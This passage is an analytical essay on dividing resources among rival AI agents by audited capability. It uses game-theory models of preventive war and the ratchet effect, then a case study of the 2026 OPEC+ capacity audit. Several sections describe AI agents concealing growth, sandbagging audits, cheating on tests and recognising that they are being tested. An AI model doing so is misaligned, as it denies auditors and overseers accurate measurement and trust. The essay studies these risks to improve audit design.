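Even an audit that every member trusts measures capability only on the day it takes place. Suppose A and B are equally strong and split 100 points per period evenly. A will double its strength by the next period and then stop growing, while B will not grow. From then on, A would win a conflict two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that the winner of a conflict takes all the points from then on, fighting destroys 10 percent of them, and a point next period is worth 0.9 points now.

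All the points, present and future, are worth 1,000 today. If B attacks now, it has an even chance of winning 900, or 450 on average. If it accepts proportional shares, it gets 50 points now and 33.3 in each later period, together worth 350 today. B would rather fight, even though both readings were correct and the shares will always match the members' strength.

A deal that also sets shares for later periods can keep the peace. A could give B all 100 points in this period and 40 in each later one, worth 460 to B. A would get nothing now and 60 points in each later period, which is what it could then expect from fighting. These shares compensate B for giving up its best chance to attack, and they do not match the members' strength in any period.

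Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when no such deal is possible. Let M be what a member could secure by fighting from a given period on, and V the value of all the points from then on. If A is the rising member, B will fight whatever A offers when

δM_A(t + 1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side is the discounted improvement in what A could win by force, and the right side is what the two members save by not fighting. A can hand over everything today, but it can't credibly promise to accept less later than it could win by fighting. In the example, the left side is 90 and the right side is 100, so peace is just possible. If A were going to triple its strength, the left side would be 157.5 and B would attack.

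When members care almost as much about the future as about the present, and fighting destroys 10 percent of the prize, the deal holds if the chance of winning shifts by no more than about 11 percentage points per period. A shift of 30 points in one step breaks the deal, but six steps of 5 points do not, as long as the members can revise their terms at each step.

Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that make their owner stronger, such as territory with military value. Computing hardware has the same effect, so if the members divide chips, a member with a larger share now can grow faster and claim more later. Dividing money would cause the same problem if members could spend it on chips, so the deal might have to limit what they do with their shares.

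### When only the growing member knows

Powell assumes that both sides can see the shift coming. Suppose instead that only A knows whether it is about to double its strength. If A is about to double its strength and says so, it gets 540 points under the deal that accounts for the shift. If it says nothing and B believes A's strength will stay the same, A gets 50 points now and 66.7 in each later period, or 650 in all, which is 110 more than it gets by telling B.

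B will allow for this possibility. Waiting is worth 500 points to B if A is staying level and 350 if A is growing, so B attacks once it thinks the chance of growth is above one in three. Suppose B first puts that chance at 20 percent, then sees A buy a large number of memory chips, which is three times as likely if A is about to grow as if it is staying level. B's estimate rises to 43 percent and it attacks, even though A is probably not growing.

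*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) reaches a similar result for states that choose whether to invest in military strength. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is peace. If rivals might miss it, a state is tempted to build up in secret and reveal its new strength only once it is in place. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from such investments rather than from ordinary economic growth. The same seems true of AI, since somebody has to decide to train a stronger model.

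*Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba 2011) combines private information with a shift in power, and finds that learning about an opponent can prolong a war. When private information is the only problem, the sides learn enough from fighting to settle. When power is also shifting, one side may become more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong, and then demand more. Wars can therefore become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last. According to Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, the shift in the 2011 model is known, so the results apply most directly to members whose growth is visible but whose strength is not.

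Measuring improvement still calls for caution. If an audit confirms that A is about to double its strength, B's estimate of the chance of that rises from 20 to 100 percent, and under proportional shares B attacks. Powell describes a similar case from the 1930s. When Germany annexed Austria, British officials did not know how much more Hitler wanted. As Britain became more certain about his aims, it concluded that it was unwilling to give him what he would accept, and it went to war. An auditor that discovers rapid growth should therefore announce it together with new terms that compensate the other members.

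A growing member can also dissuade its rivals from attacking by growing less. If A promises to stop at 1.25 times B's strength, B can expect 50 points now and 44.4 in each later period, worth 450 in all, which is as much as it would get by attacking. A gets 550 points, slightly more than the 540 it would keep if it doubled its strength and compensated B in advance.

Fuerst (2010) argues in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* that rising states often reassure their rivals, so power shifts lead to preventive attacks less often than the standard argument suggests. In Fuerst's models, a rising state can do this by limiting its own gains or making promises that would be politically damaging to break, but not by wasting resources just to show good intentions. West Germany reassured France between 1949 and 1955, and France accepted limited German rearmament. Egypt did not reassure Israel,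 which attacked it in 1956. AI agents may find it easier to agree on limits on data centres than on software, because rivals can check the data centre limits from outside.

### How long a fixed split can last

The members also need to know how often to repeat the audit. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024), a government offers rebels a share of the country's resources. The rebels' strength then changes by a random amount within a known range. Both sides see the change, but they cannot renegotiate, and either can go to war. A split guarantees peace only if both sides would accept it at both ends of the range.

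When the two sides start out equal and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, Taylor's formula for the largest safe change simplifies to a factor of

1 / (1 − 2d)

If a conflict destroys 10 percent of the prize, the factor is 1.25. A member that has become 1.25 times as strong as its rival wins 55.6 percent of the time, so fighting for the remaining 90 points is worth 50 points to it, the same as an even split. If either member might pull further ahead than that, no fixed split is safe, because giving one of them more than 50 points would make the other readier to fight.

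If relative strength can double in six months, it can reach 1.25 times its starting level in about 59 days. The table gives the longest safe interval for other cases, assuming steady growth.

| Share of the prize that a conflict destroys | Largest safe change in relative strength | Interval if relative strength can double in six months | Interval if it can double in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
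| 20% | 1.67 times | 4.4 months | 2.2 months |
| 10% | 1.25 times | 1.9 months | 1 month |
| 5% | 1.11 times | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2% | 1.04 times | 11 days | 5 days |

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model, so its current methods would be too slow for the interval in the last row. Even in the second row, the members should start each audit early enough for the new shares to take effect within 59 days. The table also leaves out the problem in the first example, where B attacked because it expected its share to keep shrinking, so the real intervals may have to be shorter.

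The safe interval between audits depends on how far apart the members' strengths can grow. If two members both double their strength in the same six months, their relative strength stays the same. Suppose an auditor knows only that each member doubles its strength every four to six months. The fastest possible member then gains one doubling a year on the slowest, and the safe interval at a 10 percent loss is almost four months. The auditor could therefore halve the number of audits by establishing reliable limits on improvement rates, without measuring each member's exact rate.

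A split between unequal members can tolerate slightly more unseen improvement than a split between equals. If one member is three times as strong as the other, a split of about 72–28 remains safe until their relative strength changes by a factor of 1.35. The weaker member would probably lose a conflict even after a lucky improvement, so it has less reason to start one.

Taylor's model also shows why a weaker member might want its growth to be unpredictable. If the two sides are equally strong, war destroys 10 percent of the prize, and the government knows that their strengths will not change, it can offer the rebels 45 points and be sure they will accept. If the rebels' strength may rise by a factor of 1.25, the government has to offer 50 to be sure. The rebels gain 5 points without fighting or becoming any stronger on average.

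This works only while the government wants guaranteed peace. When uncertainty is higher, it may prefer to offer less and risk a war. By Taylor's formulas, a government three times as strong as the rebels takes that risk once the possible change exceeds a factor of about 1.30, although a split that guarantees peace exists up to 1.35. The members can avoid this risk by agreeing on a rule for shares beforehand, so that the strongest member does not make the offers.

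### How fast AI improves, and how much of it rivals can see

Nobody has measured how quickly the strengths of rival AI agents could diverge, so the six months in the table is an assumption. Faisal reports that the length of task leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and six months does not look extreme by comparison.

If task length measured strength, and one member improved at that rate while its rival stayed level, they would need an audit about every five weeks at a 10 percent loss. The rival would probably improve too, which would allow longer intervals between audits. But a member that is better at research may improve faster, so a small lead could grow.

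Some abilities may improve too suddenly for a doubling time to describe them. In the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's best score rose from about 8 percent in July to about 63 percent in September. A similar jump in a skill that matters more in a conflict, such as breaking into a rival's computers, could happen entirely between two audits.

Rivals might not notice such a jump, because a member can keep its best model to itself and use it only for research. If the member published the model's discoveries, rivals would get some idea of what the model could do, but they could not test it. If the member kept the discoveries secret too, rivals would know even less.

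### Why members hold back

If the deal penalizes members in advance for expected growth, they will try to appear to be growing slowly. Economists call a similar problem the *ratchet effect*. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), Weitzman studied a factory that earns a bonus for every unit above its target. If the factory does well, the planner raises next year's target, so the manager has a reason to limit output this year.

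Suppose the planner adds a fraction λ of any excess to the next target. An extra unit this year then earns a bonus now but lowers later bonuses. The manager keeps only this fraction of the original reward:

(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δλ)

When δ is 0.9, the manager keeps 10 percent of the bonus if the target rises by the whole excess, 18 percent if it rises by half, and 53 percent if it rises by a tenth. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, trace the problem to the planner's inability to promise not to use what it learns.

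The same thing can happen with an index. Suppose A scored 50 at the last audit and could score 60 now, while its only rival stays at 50. If the rival assumes that A will keep growing at the same rate, it expects A to score 72 next time and wants compensation today. If A sandbags and scores 55, it loses about 2 points of its current share, but the rival expects only 60.5 next time and demands less compensation. Staying silent about growth was worth 110 points in the first example, so A might accept that loss for many periods.

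Plain proportional shares avoid the ratchet effect because a higher score brings a larger share. But they also ignore the future growth that made B want to attack. The members therefore have to choose between rewarding growth they can see and charging for growth they expect. They could reduce the ratchet effect by measuring current strength every two months but revising the charge for expected growth only once a year. This would be risky if a member grew much faster than expected during the year.

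Fey and colleagues describe a version of the effect in rental markets, which Hart and Tirole modelled in 1988. A tenant who accepts a high rent reveals that they would probably pay more, so the landlord can raise the rent next time. Tenants foresee this and become reluctant to accept a high rent.

In a one-time crisis, however, Fey and colleagues find that accepting an offer does not expose a country to new demands. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning, and the second would lose either 5 or 15 points in a war. The first demands 65 points, because it would lose 5 points in a war and thinks its rival would probably lose 15. Only a rival that would lose 15 accepts. The first country now knows its rival would lose 15, but 65 was already the most that such a rival would concede, so it has no reason to reopen the deal. This is reassuring for a deal about current strength, but less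 so when members grow, because each audit can then change what they can demand.

Cartels also have members with lasting private advantages. *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) models firms that can all see each other's prices but privately know their own production costs, which tend to stay similar from one period to the next. The firms would save money by letting whichever has the lowest costs produce more. But if costs never change, the firms are patient and the possible costs follow a common kind of distribution, the best scheme is for all to charge the same price and share the market equally. When costs do change, the best scheme gives firms with lower costs some extra sales.

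A likely reason is that a firm with high costs will admit it only if the others can reward it later, for example by letting it sell more once its costs have fallen. A firm whose costs never fall would never get that reward. Members that improve at different rates would have the same difficulty. If one always grows faster, the others gain nothing by admitting that they are slow, and claims alone support little more than an equal split, as in Fey and Ramsay's analysis of unverified claims about strength.

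Members could take turns more easily if leads were short. In July, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol's record on ARC-AGI-3 after only about two weeks. But a member whose lead helps it improve faster may stay ahead for much longer, and the others have the most reason to worry about such a member.

### Letting members bet on their own growth

The members can learn whether one of them expects to improve by offering it a choice. One option is a fixed 30 points. The other is 25 points, plus 15 more if the member passes a harder test at the next audit. The second option is worth more on average if the member's chance of passing is above one in three. A member with a 10 percent chance expects 26.5 points from the second option, so it takes the first. A member with a 60 percent chance expects 34, so it takes the second.

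The later test is essential because it can separate members with different improvement rates. A bonus for passing it is worth more to a member that expects to grow. If the deal offered only a choice of fixed shares, all members would take the largest, because a given share is worth the same to each. Similarly, as Fey and colleagues point out, a country in a crisis cannot separate strong rivals from weak ones by improving its offer over time. A settlement is worth the same to both, so a weak rival will also reject the first offer and wait for the better one.

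The choice also reverses the reason for cheating. When expected growth counts against members, they want to look slow, which auditors are bad at catching. Here a fast-growing member wants to pass, so the main risk is inflated results, which fresh tasks and fixed rules can limit. If a slow member could cheat well enough to pass 40 percent of the time, it would expect 31 points from the second option and take it, and the others would learn nothing from its choice. Conversely, if the test wrongly failed half of those that deserved to pass, the fast member's chance would fall from 60 to 30 percent, and it would take the fixed 30 points.

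The members can adjust the options to suit the test's weaknesses. The table uses assumed chances of passing honestly, 10 percent for the slow member and 60 percent for the fast one. The third column gives the chance that an attempt to cheat turns a fail into a pass.

| Options | Break-even chance of passing | Slow member takes the bet if cheating works more than | Fast member refuses the bet if the test wrongly fails more than |
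|---|---|---|---|
| 30, or 25 plus 15 | 33% | 26% | 44% |
| 30, or 20 plus 24 | 42% | 35% | 31% |
| 30, or 20 plus 20 | 50% | 44% | 17% |

The break-even chance should therefore be higher if the test is easy to cheat on and lower if it often fails capable members. The figures assume that members care only about their average number of points, but a member that dislikes risk might take the fixed share even if it expects to grow.

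The choice reveals likely growth before it happens, which can provoke an attack. In the first example, B attacked if it thought that A had more than a one-in-three chance of doubling its strength. If passing the later test meant doubling, a member that took the bet would reveal a 60 percent chance. The 5 points it gives up now would be too few to prevent an attack, since B in that example needed 50 extra points in the current period and more in later ones to prefer peace. The members could have a sealed program of the kind described earlier collect the choices and reveal only the total given to the others. With only two members, though, the total would reveal the choice.

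A member that is planning a surprise attack may take the fixed share anyway. It gives up only 4 points on average, which is a small loss if the attack is likely to succeed. A larger bonus would make hiding improvement less attractive, but it would come out of the other members' shares and give slow members more reason to cheat.

### Early audits and open research budgets

Members can also agree on triggers for an early audit, such as a new data centre, a sharp rise in electricity use, or a published result that no earlier model could have produced. Suppose audits are two months apart and a member's strength jumps at a random time between them. The split is then out of date for a month on average. If triggers catch 70 percent of jumps and lead to an audit within a week, the average falls to about two weeks.

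Triggers work best for hardware changes. A member that finds a better training method and uses it on the same chips may set off none of them. Under proportional shares, such a member usually has a reason to request an audit, because a higher reading brings it a larger share. A member that is hiding its strength will not request one, so the other members should be able to, but they could misuse this right to interrupt a competitor's work. A simple safeguard is to make the member that requests an audit pay for it unless the reading changes by more than an agreed amount, such as 5 percent.

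A member might also ask to postpone an audit. Its hardware may have failed, or it may want time to finish growing before anyone notices, and the others often cannot tell which. If the safe interval is 59 days, the members could schedule audits every 45 days and allow two weeks for genuine problems. After that, a late member could lose a fixed number of points per day whatever its reason, so nobody would have to judge its excuse.

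If each member discloses its research effort, the others can anticipate its growth instead of discovering it afterwards, as they would with a trigger. Each could report how much computing power it uses to train new models and run experiments. Debs and Monteiro's result supports this approach, since the states in their model stay at peace when rivals can see every investment. But the result assumes that rivals who see an investment know what it will produce.

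AI research may become much more productive between one audit and the next. If a member's research efficiency doubled every three months while its budget stayed the same, after a year it would get 16 times as much from each unit of experimental computing power. Its rivals would underestimate its growth even though its reports were accurate. Reports can also miss some improvement, because a member can call training "maintenance" or learn from its ordinary work. Disclosing a detailed research plan would help competitors copy the research.

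Members could limit these problems by reporting only the total computing power they use for research and using that total to set the date of the next audit. If the total suggested that a member could double its relative strength in three months, the others would measure it monthly. If doubling would take a year, they would measure it about every four months. After each audit, the auditor would need to update its estimate of how much growth a given amount of computing power produces, based on how much the member had actually improved. It would also have to compare the reports with electricity use, because a member that wanted fewer audits would have a reason to underreport its research.

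## The oil producers' capacity audit of 2026

In 2026 a group of oil producers tried to use an audited index to divide production among themselves. No AI agents have divided anything this way. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) limits its members' output to support the price of oil. Since 2016 it has done this jointly with Russia and several other producers, in an alliance known as OPEC+. In late 2025 the alliance, which then had 22 members, agreed to base output quotas on an outside measurement of how much each country could produce. A year later it had the measurements, but its members could not agree to use them.

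### Declared reserves in the 1980s

OPEC members have long had reasons to doubt each other's figures. OPEC introduced individual quotas in the early 1980s, and members spent much of the decade arguing about how to set them. One idea was to base them partly on a country's reserves, the oil it could still profitably extract. In the mid-1980s Kuwait raised its declared reserves by more than a third. Iran, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela also announced large increases, and Saudi Arabia later raised its figure by about half. Together the six added nearly 300 billion barrels, although nobody had announced discoveries on that scale.

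The timing suggests that the countries were competing for quotas. Several of the new totals also barely changed for years, even though the countries kept pumping oil. But this evidence is circumstantial, and there are other explanations. Many of the old estimates came from foreign companies that ran the fields before governments took over, and those companies may have been cautious. Venezuela had started to count more of its heavy oil. Iran and Iraq were at war, and neither wanted to look like the smaller power. OPEC also never adopted a formula that turned reserves into quotas, so countries could use a higher figure only as an argument in negotiations.

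A country can also raise its figure for political reasons and still be roughly right. Before Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, sold shares in 2019, the Dallas consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton audited a large part of its reserves and came close to the company's own estimate. Quotas probably explain why so many members revised their figures within a few years of one another, but that does not mean the new figures were wrong.

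Most of the six gained little relative to the others. Saudi Arabia's share of their combined reserves fell from about two-fifths to a little over a third, despite the large increase in its own figure. The UAE gained most, because its figure roughly tripled. A member that had not raised its figure would have lost share, as the honest member B did when A and C both overstated their strength.

### Old baselines and Angola's exit

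Until 2026 OPEC+ calculated each country's quota from a *baseline*, which was the country's output in a month the members had negotiated, for most of them October 2018. PE Media Network, a trade publisher, gives the example of a country with a baseline of 2 million barrels a day that can now pump only 1.8 million. That country can agree to "cut" 100,000 barrels and still run every well at its limit. Old fields can decline by as much as 8 percent a year. Without new investment, a country whose fields all declined at that rate would lose about a third of its capacity in five years.

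The alliance asked the consultancies Rystad, Wood Mackenzie and IHS for independent assessments, and in June 2023 ministers raised the baselines of the UAE and several other members and lowered those of Nigeria and Angola. In December Angola announced it was leaving OPEC because its new target was lower than it had requested. Angola's output had been falling, so a lower target would have done little to limit its production at first, but it would have mattered more if new investment had later raised output.

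Disagreements about the process delayed the next set of baselines from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027, according to Argus' *Opec+ to discuss update to production capacities* (2025). Iraq and Nigeria were already asking for higher baselines, and Argus could not tell whether their capacity had grown.

### The method they agreed on

On 30 November 2025 Opec+ ministers approved a way to measure each member's *maximum sustainable capacity*. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) defines this as the highest average daily output of crude oil that a country can reach within 90 days and then sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. A country that can pump 1.2 million barrels a day but has to shut its fields for one month a year therefore has a capacity of 1.1 million.

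PE Media Network considers the OPEC+ definition the strictest in use. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy supply, also allows 90 days to reach full output but requires a country to sustain it only for "an extended period".

Each member's quota would be the same percentage of its capacity, according to Enterprise's *Opec+’s new capacity audit, explained*, which cites Bloomberg. This is the proportional rule from the first example, with strength measured in barrels. The auditors were to finish by September 2026, and the alliance would repeat the audit every year. The auditors would also count planned drilling and new projects, so a member could get credit for some growth before it happened. Enterprise expected the Gulf states to invest heavily to raise their measured capacity, as Norway's cement makers had done.

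*OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan* (Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova, 2025) reports that the alliance chose DeGolyer and MacNaughton to assess 19 of its 22 members. The firm would examine wells, reservoirs and investment plans field by field. Russia, Venezuela and Iran, all under American sanctions, objected to an American firm. The alliance planned to have another firm, reportedly from India, assess Russia and Venezuela. Iran chose instead to use its average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by analysts and the trade press.

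This compromise got everyone to sign, but it meant one index would combine three kinds of measurement. An error common to every reading would cancel out, but if only the firm assessing Russia overestimated capacity, Russia would gain at the others' expense. Russia's quota is almost 10 million barrels a day, so a 5 percent error would come to about half a million barrels a day.

Iran's method was also weak because it used average output over three months that Iran knew about in advance, while the other producers had to show what they could sustain for a year. In peacetime, Iran could have raised the average by pumping unusually hard during those months. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war was still going on in the autumn, so the average may reflect the war more than the state of Iran's oilfields.

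The attack also showed why a country might not want a rival's firm to study its oil industry. PE Media Network notes that many members treat oilfield data as a state secret and see admitting foreign consultants, especially American ones, as a major political concession. Under the original timetable, an American firm would have been assessing Iran's fields when the war began. Even if the firm had kept everything confidential, Iran would have had to trust it to resist pressure from the US government.

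### The disputes of 2026

The UAE left the alliance in May 2026, before the auditors were due to report. It had wanted a higher quota for years, and Enterprise had listed it among the countries most likely to benefit from the new method. But even an accurate measurement of its capacity would have left some of that capacity idle. In August 2025 OPEC+ countries produced 42.4 million barrels a day, about 88.5 percent of the capacity the IEA estimated for them. At that percentage, the UAE's capacity of 4.85 million barrels a day would have given it a quota of about 4.3 million, and by leaving it could try to sell the rest.

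On 7 June the remaining members' ministers affirmed that they should complete the audit and use the results for 2027, according to the statement published by SHANA (2026), the Iranian oil ministry's news agency. In mid-November OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham Al Ghais, praised the process as independent and objective.

By then Iraq was disputing its result. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the preliminary findings put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq considered too low. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* cites slightly different figures from Bloomberg, an assessment of 5 million and an Iraqi claim of 5.2 million. The table shows the quota each figure would give Iraq if quotas were again 88.5 percent of capacity. Iraq's existing quota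 was 4.431 million.

| Iraq's capacity, in million barrels a day | Where the figure comes from | Resulting quota |
|---|---|---|
| 4.87 | IEA estimate | 4.31 |
| 4.9 | Audit, according to Reuters | 4.34 |
| 5.0 | Audit, according to Bloomberg | 4.43 |
| 5.2 | Iraq's claim, according to Bloomberg | 4.60 |
| 6.67 | Capacity needed for the quota Iraq requested | 5.90 |

On these assumptions, the audit would have left Iraq's quota unchanged at best and might have cut it slightly. Accepting Iraq's claim of 5.2 million barrels a day instead of the lower audit figure would have added about 270,000 barrels a day to its quota, worth almost $9 billion a year before costs at late-November prices. Iraq could earn this only if it could pump and ship the extra oil. If the alliance kept its total output the same, the other members' quotas would have to fall by the same amount.

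The last row is harder to explain as a disagreement about measurement. Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy said the country was negotiating for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, according to Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026). That is more than Iraq said it could sustain. A senior Iraqi energy official told Reuters that the country needed to produce more to support its economy and that Saudi Arabia did not face the same pressure. An audit of capacity cannot settle this argument, because it is about need.

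Iraq's production claims weakened its case. *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push* (Scott, 2026) reports that the IEA estimated Iraq's September output at 4.1 million barrels a day, while Iraq claimed more than 5 million. If Iraq was right, it was exceeding its quota by at least 569,000 barrels a day. Iraq replied that its exports were within the limits, but the quotas apply to production.

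An OPEC+ member could prove its capacity most convincingly by pumping at full capacity for a year, but that would break its quota. Lawler and colleagues point out that members had not pumped freely for more than five years, so it was hard to judge how much they could produce. The auditors could inspect wells and review plans, but much of the capacity they were measuring had been idle for years.

Kazakhstan also considered its assessment too low, according to people who spoke to Reuters. *Казахстан опроверг сообщения Reuters о разногласиях с ОПЕК+* (2026), an article in the Kazakh newspaper Aq Zhaiyq, reports that the country's energy ministry denied this the day after the meeting. Both reported complaints were that an assessment was too low, as one would expect when a higher assessment earns a larger quota. Either complaint could still be right, although the audit's figures for Iraq were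 close to the IEA's separate estimate.

On 29 November the alliance postponed its decision. Members that wanted more talks with the consultants have until the end of March 2027. Ministers will then set output levels on 6 June, or earlier if market conditions allow. Delegates said existing quotas would stay in place for the first quarter, although the official statement did not list them. Countries were due to prepare their data for the second annual audit in January and February. The audit itself was due to start in March and, if that timetable holds, will begin before the deadline for talks about the first.

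Iraq had warned that it might leave OPEC. On 30 November, a few days after Saudi Arabia rejected its request for a higher quota, Reuters reported that Iraq was leaning towards suspending its membership. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Iraq's oil ministry then denied considering either step and called its objection "purely technical". The threat may have been a bargaining tactic, but OPEC had already lost Angola and the UAE over quotas, so the other members could not safely ignore it.

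### How much of this was the war

The official reason for the delay was uncertainty in the oil market, and the uncertainty was real. Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026) reports that oil had ranged from $72 to $114 a barrel since the attack on Iran and that the conflict had slowed tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route out of the Persian Gulf. The main producers had kept their targets unchanged since September. They might well have postponed a decision on 2027 output even if every member had accepted its capacity figure.

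The war also made capacity harder to measure. Iranian attacks damaged infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and many members were producing far less than they could in peacetime. Jorge Leon, an analyst at Rystad, said that any country producing too little could plausibly call its shortfall temporary. Under the agreed definition, a damaged field keeps its capacity if its owner can restore full output in 80 days, but not if that takes 100. Auditors therefore had to forecast repairs as well as assess oilfields.

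Such forecasts could greatly affect Russia's quota. In October Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day, about 1.6 million below its quota, while Ukraine was attacking its energy infrastructure and Western sanctions were restricting its trade. Russia's quota should fall sharply if most of the shortfall is permanent, but a cut would punish it for temporary damage if the shortfall ends with the war. The shortfall is about five times the difference between the audit's lower figure for Iraq and Iraq's own claim.

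The quarrel over the index started before the war. Angola had already left, and members had twice postponed new baselines by September 2025. The war gave Iraq a stronger reason to want a higher number, but it cannot explain why Iraq objected to a particular one. World Oil's *Iraq seeks higher OPEC quota amid post-war production push* (2026) reported in June that Iraq wanted a larger quota to recover lost revenue, and that officials had briefly raised the possibility of leaving. This was months before anyone reported the audit's findings, so the audit did not create the threat to leave, though it did give Iraq a specific figure to contest.

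American pressure was a third cause. Ya Libnan's *Iraq considering suspending OPEC membership* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 US officials encouraged Iraq's prime minister to consider leaving OPEC, while American oil companies were planning new investments in Iraq. That support made leaving more attractive and so gave Iraq more bargaining power, but it did not increase Iraq's capacity, so even a perfect audit of its oilfields would not have measured it.

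Johnston (2026), in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, blames both the war and the audits for freezing the alliance's policy, and says Iraq wanted an unreasonably high capacity figure. That seems fair. The war is probably enough to explain why ministers did not set new output levels. The dispute over the audit better explains why they also failed to approve the capacity figures, which they could have recorded for use after the war.

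The delay mattered less to the members than it might have in a normal year. Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) quotes Leon's forecast that the alliance would enter 2027 producing over 2 million barrels a day less than its quotas allowed. By the IEA's estimate, Iraq itself was below its quota in September. A higher quota would have helped Iraq little until it could pump and export more, so the argument was mainly about later years. The disagreement might have been harder to postpone if quotas had been keeping many members from producing more.

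### Where the comparison with AI fails

The audit faced several of the problems an AI index would face. Members had an incentive to dispute low readings, the auditor needed access to secrets, and some members did not trust the auditor's home country. The members agreed on a method before they knew their results, which should have made agreement easier. Iraq still rejected its result, and the method gave the other members no way to make Iraq accept it.

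In other ways, the oil producers had an easier task. They were measuring one physical quantity in an agreed unit, barrels a day. AI agents would first have to decide how much skill at programming is worth compared with skill at negotiating or hacking. An oil producer that wants a larger quota also has little reason to understate its capacity, so auditors can concentrate on exaggeration. Auditors of AI agents have to consider sandbagging too, and an agent, unlike an oilfield, might recognise that it is being tested.

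Oil capacity also changes slowly. The UAE planned to increase its capacity from 4.85 to 5 million barrels a day by 2027, a rise of about 3 percent. The audit was supposed to take nine months, which is reasonable when capacity changes that slowly. If one AI agent doubled its measured strength every 3.6 months while its rival stayed level, their relative strength would change by a factor of more than five over those nine months. A further six-month delay, like the one OPEC+ agreed to, would make the measurements almost useless for setting shares.

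No one can copy an oil well, so the alliance did not have to guard against members registering copies of themselves. Copying would create that risk among AI agents, but it would also make one part of an audit easier, because an auditor could run a copy of an agent at full strength for a few days while the original kept working within the limits of the deal. Iraq would have to use its working oilfields to show that it can pump 5.2 million barrels a day.
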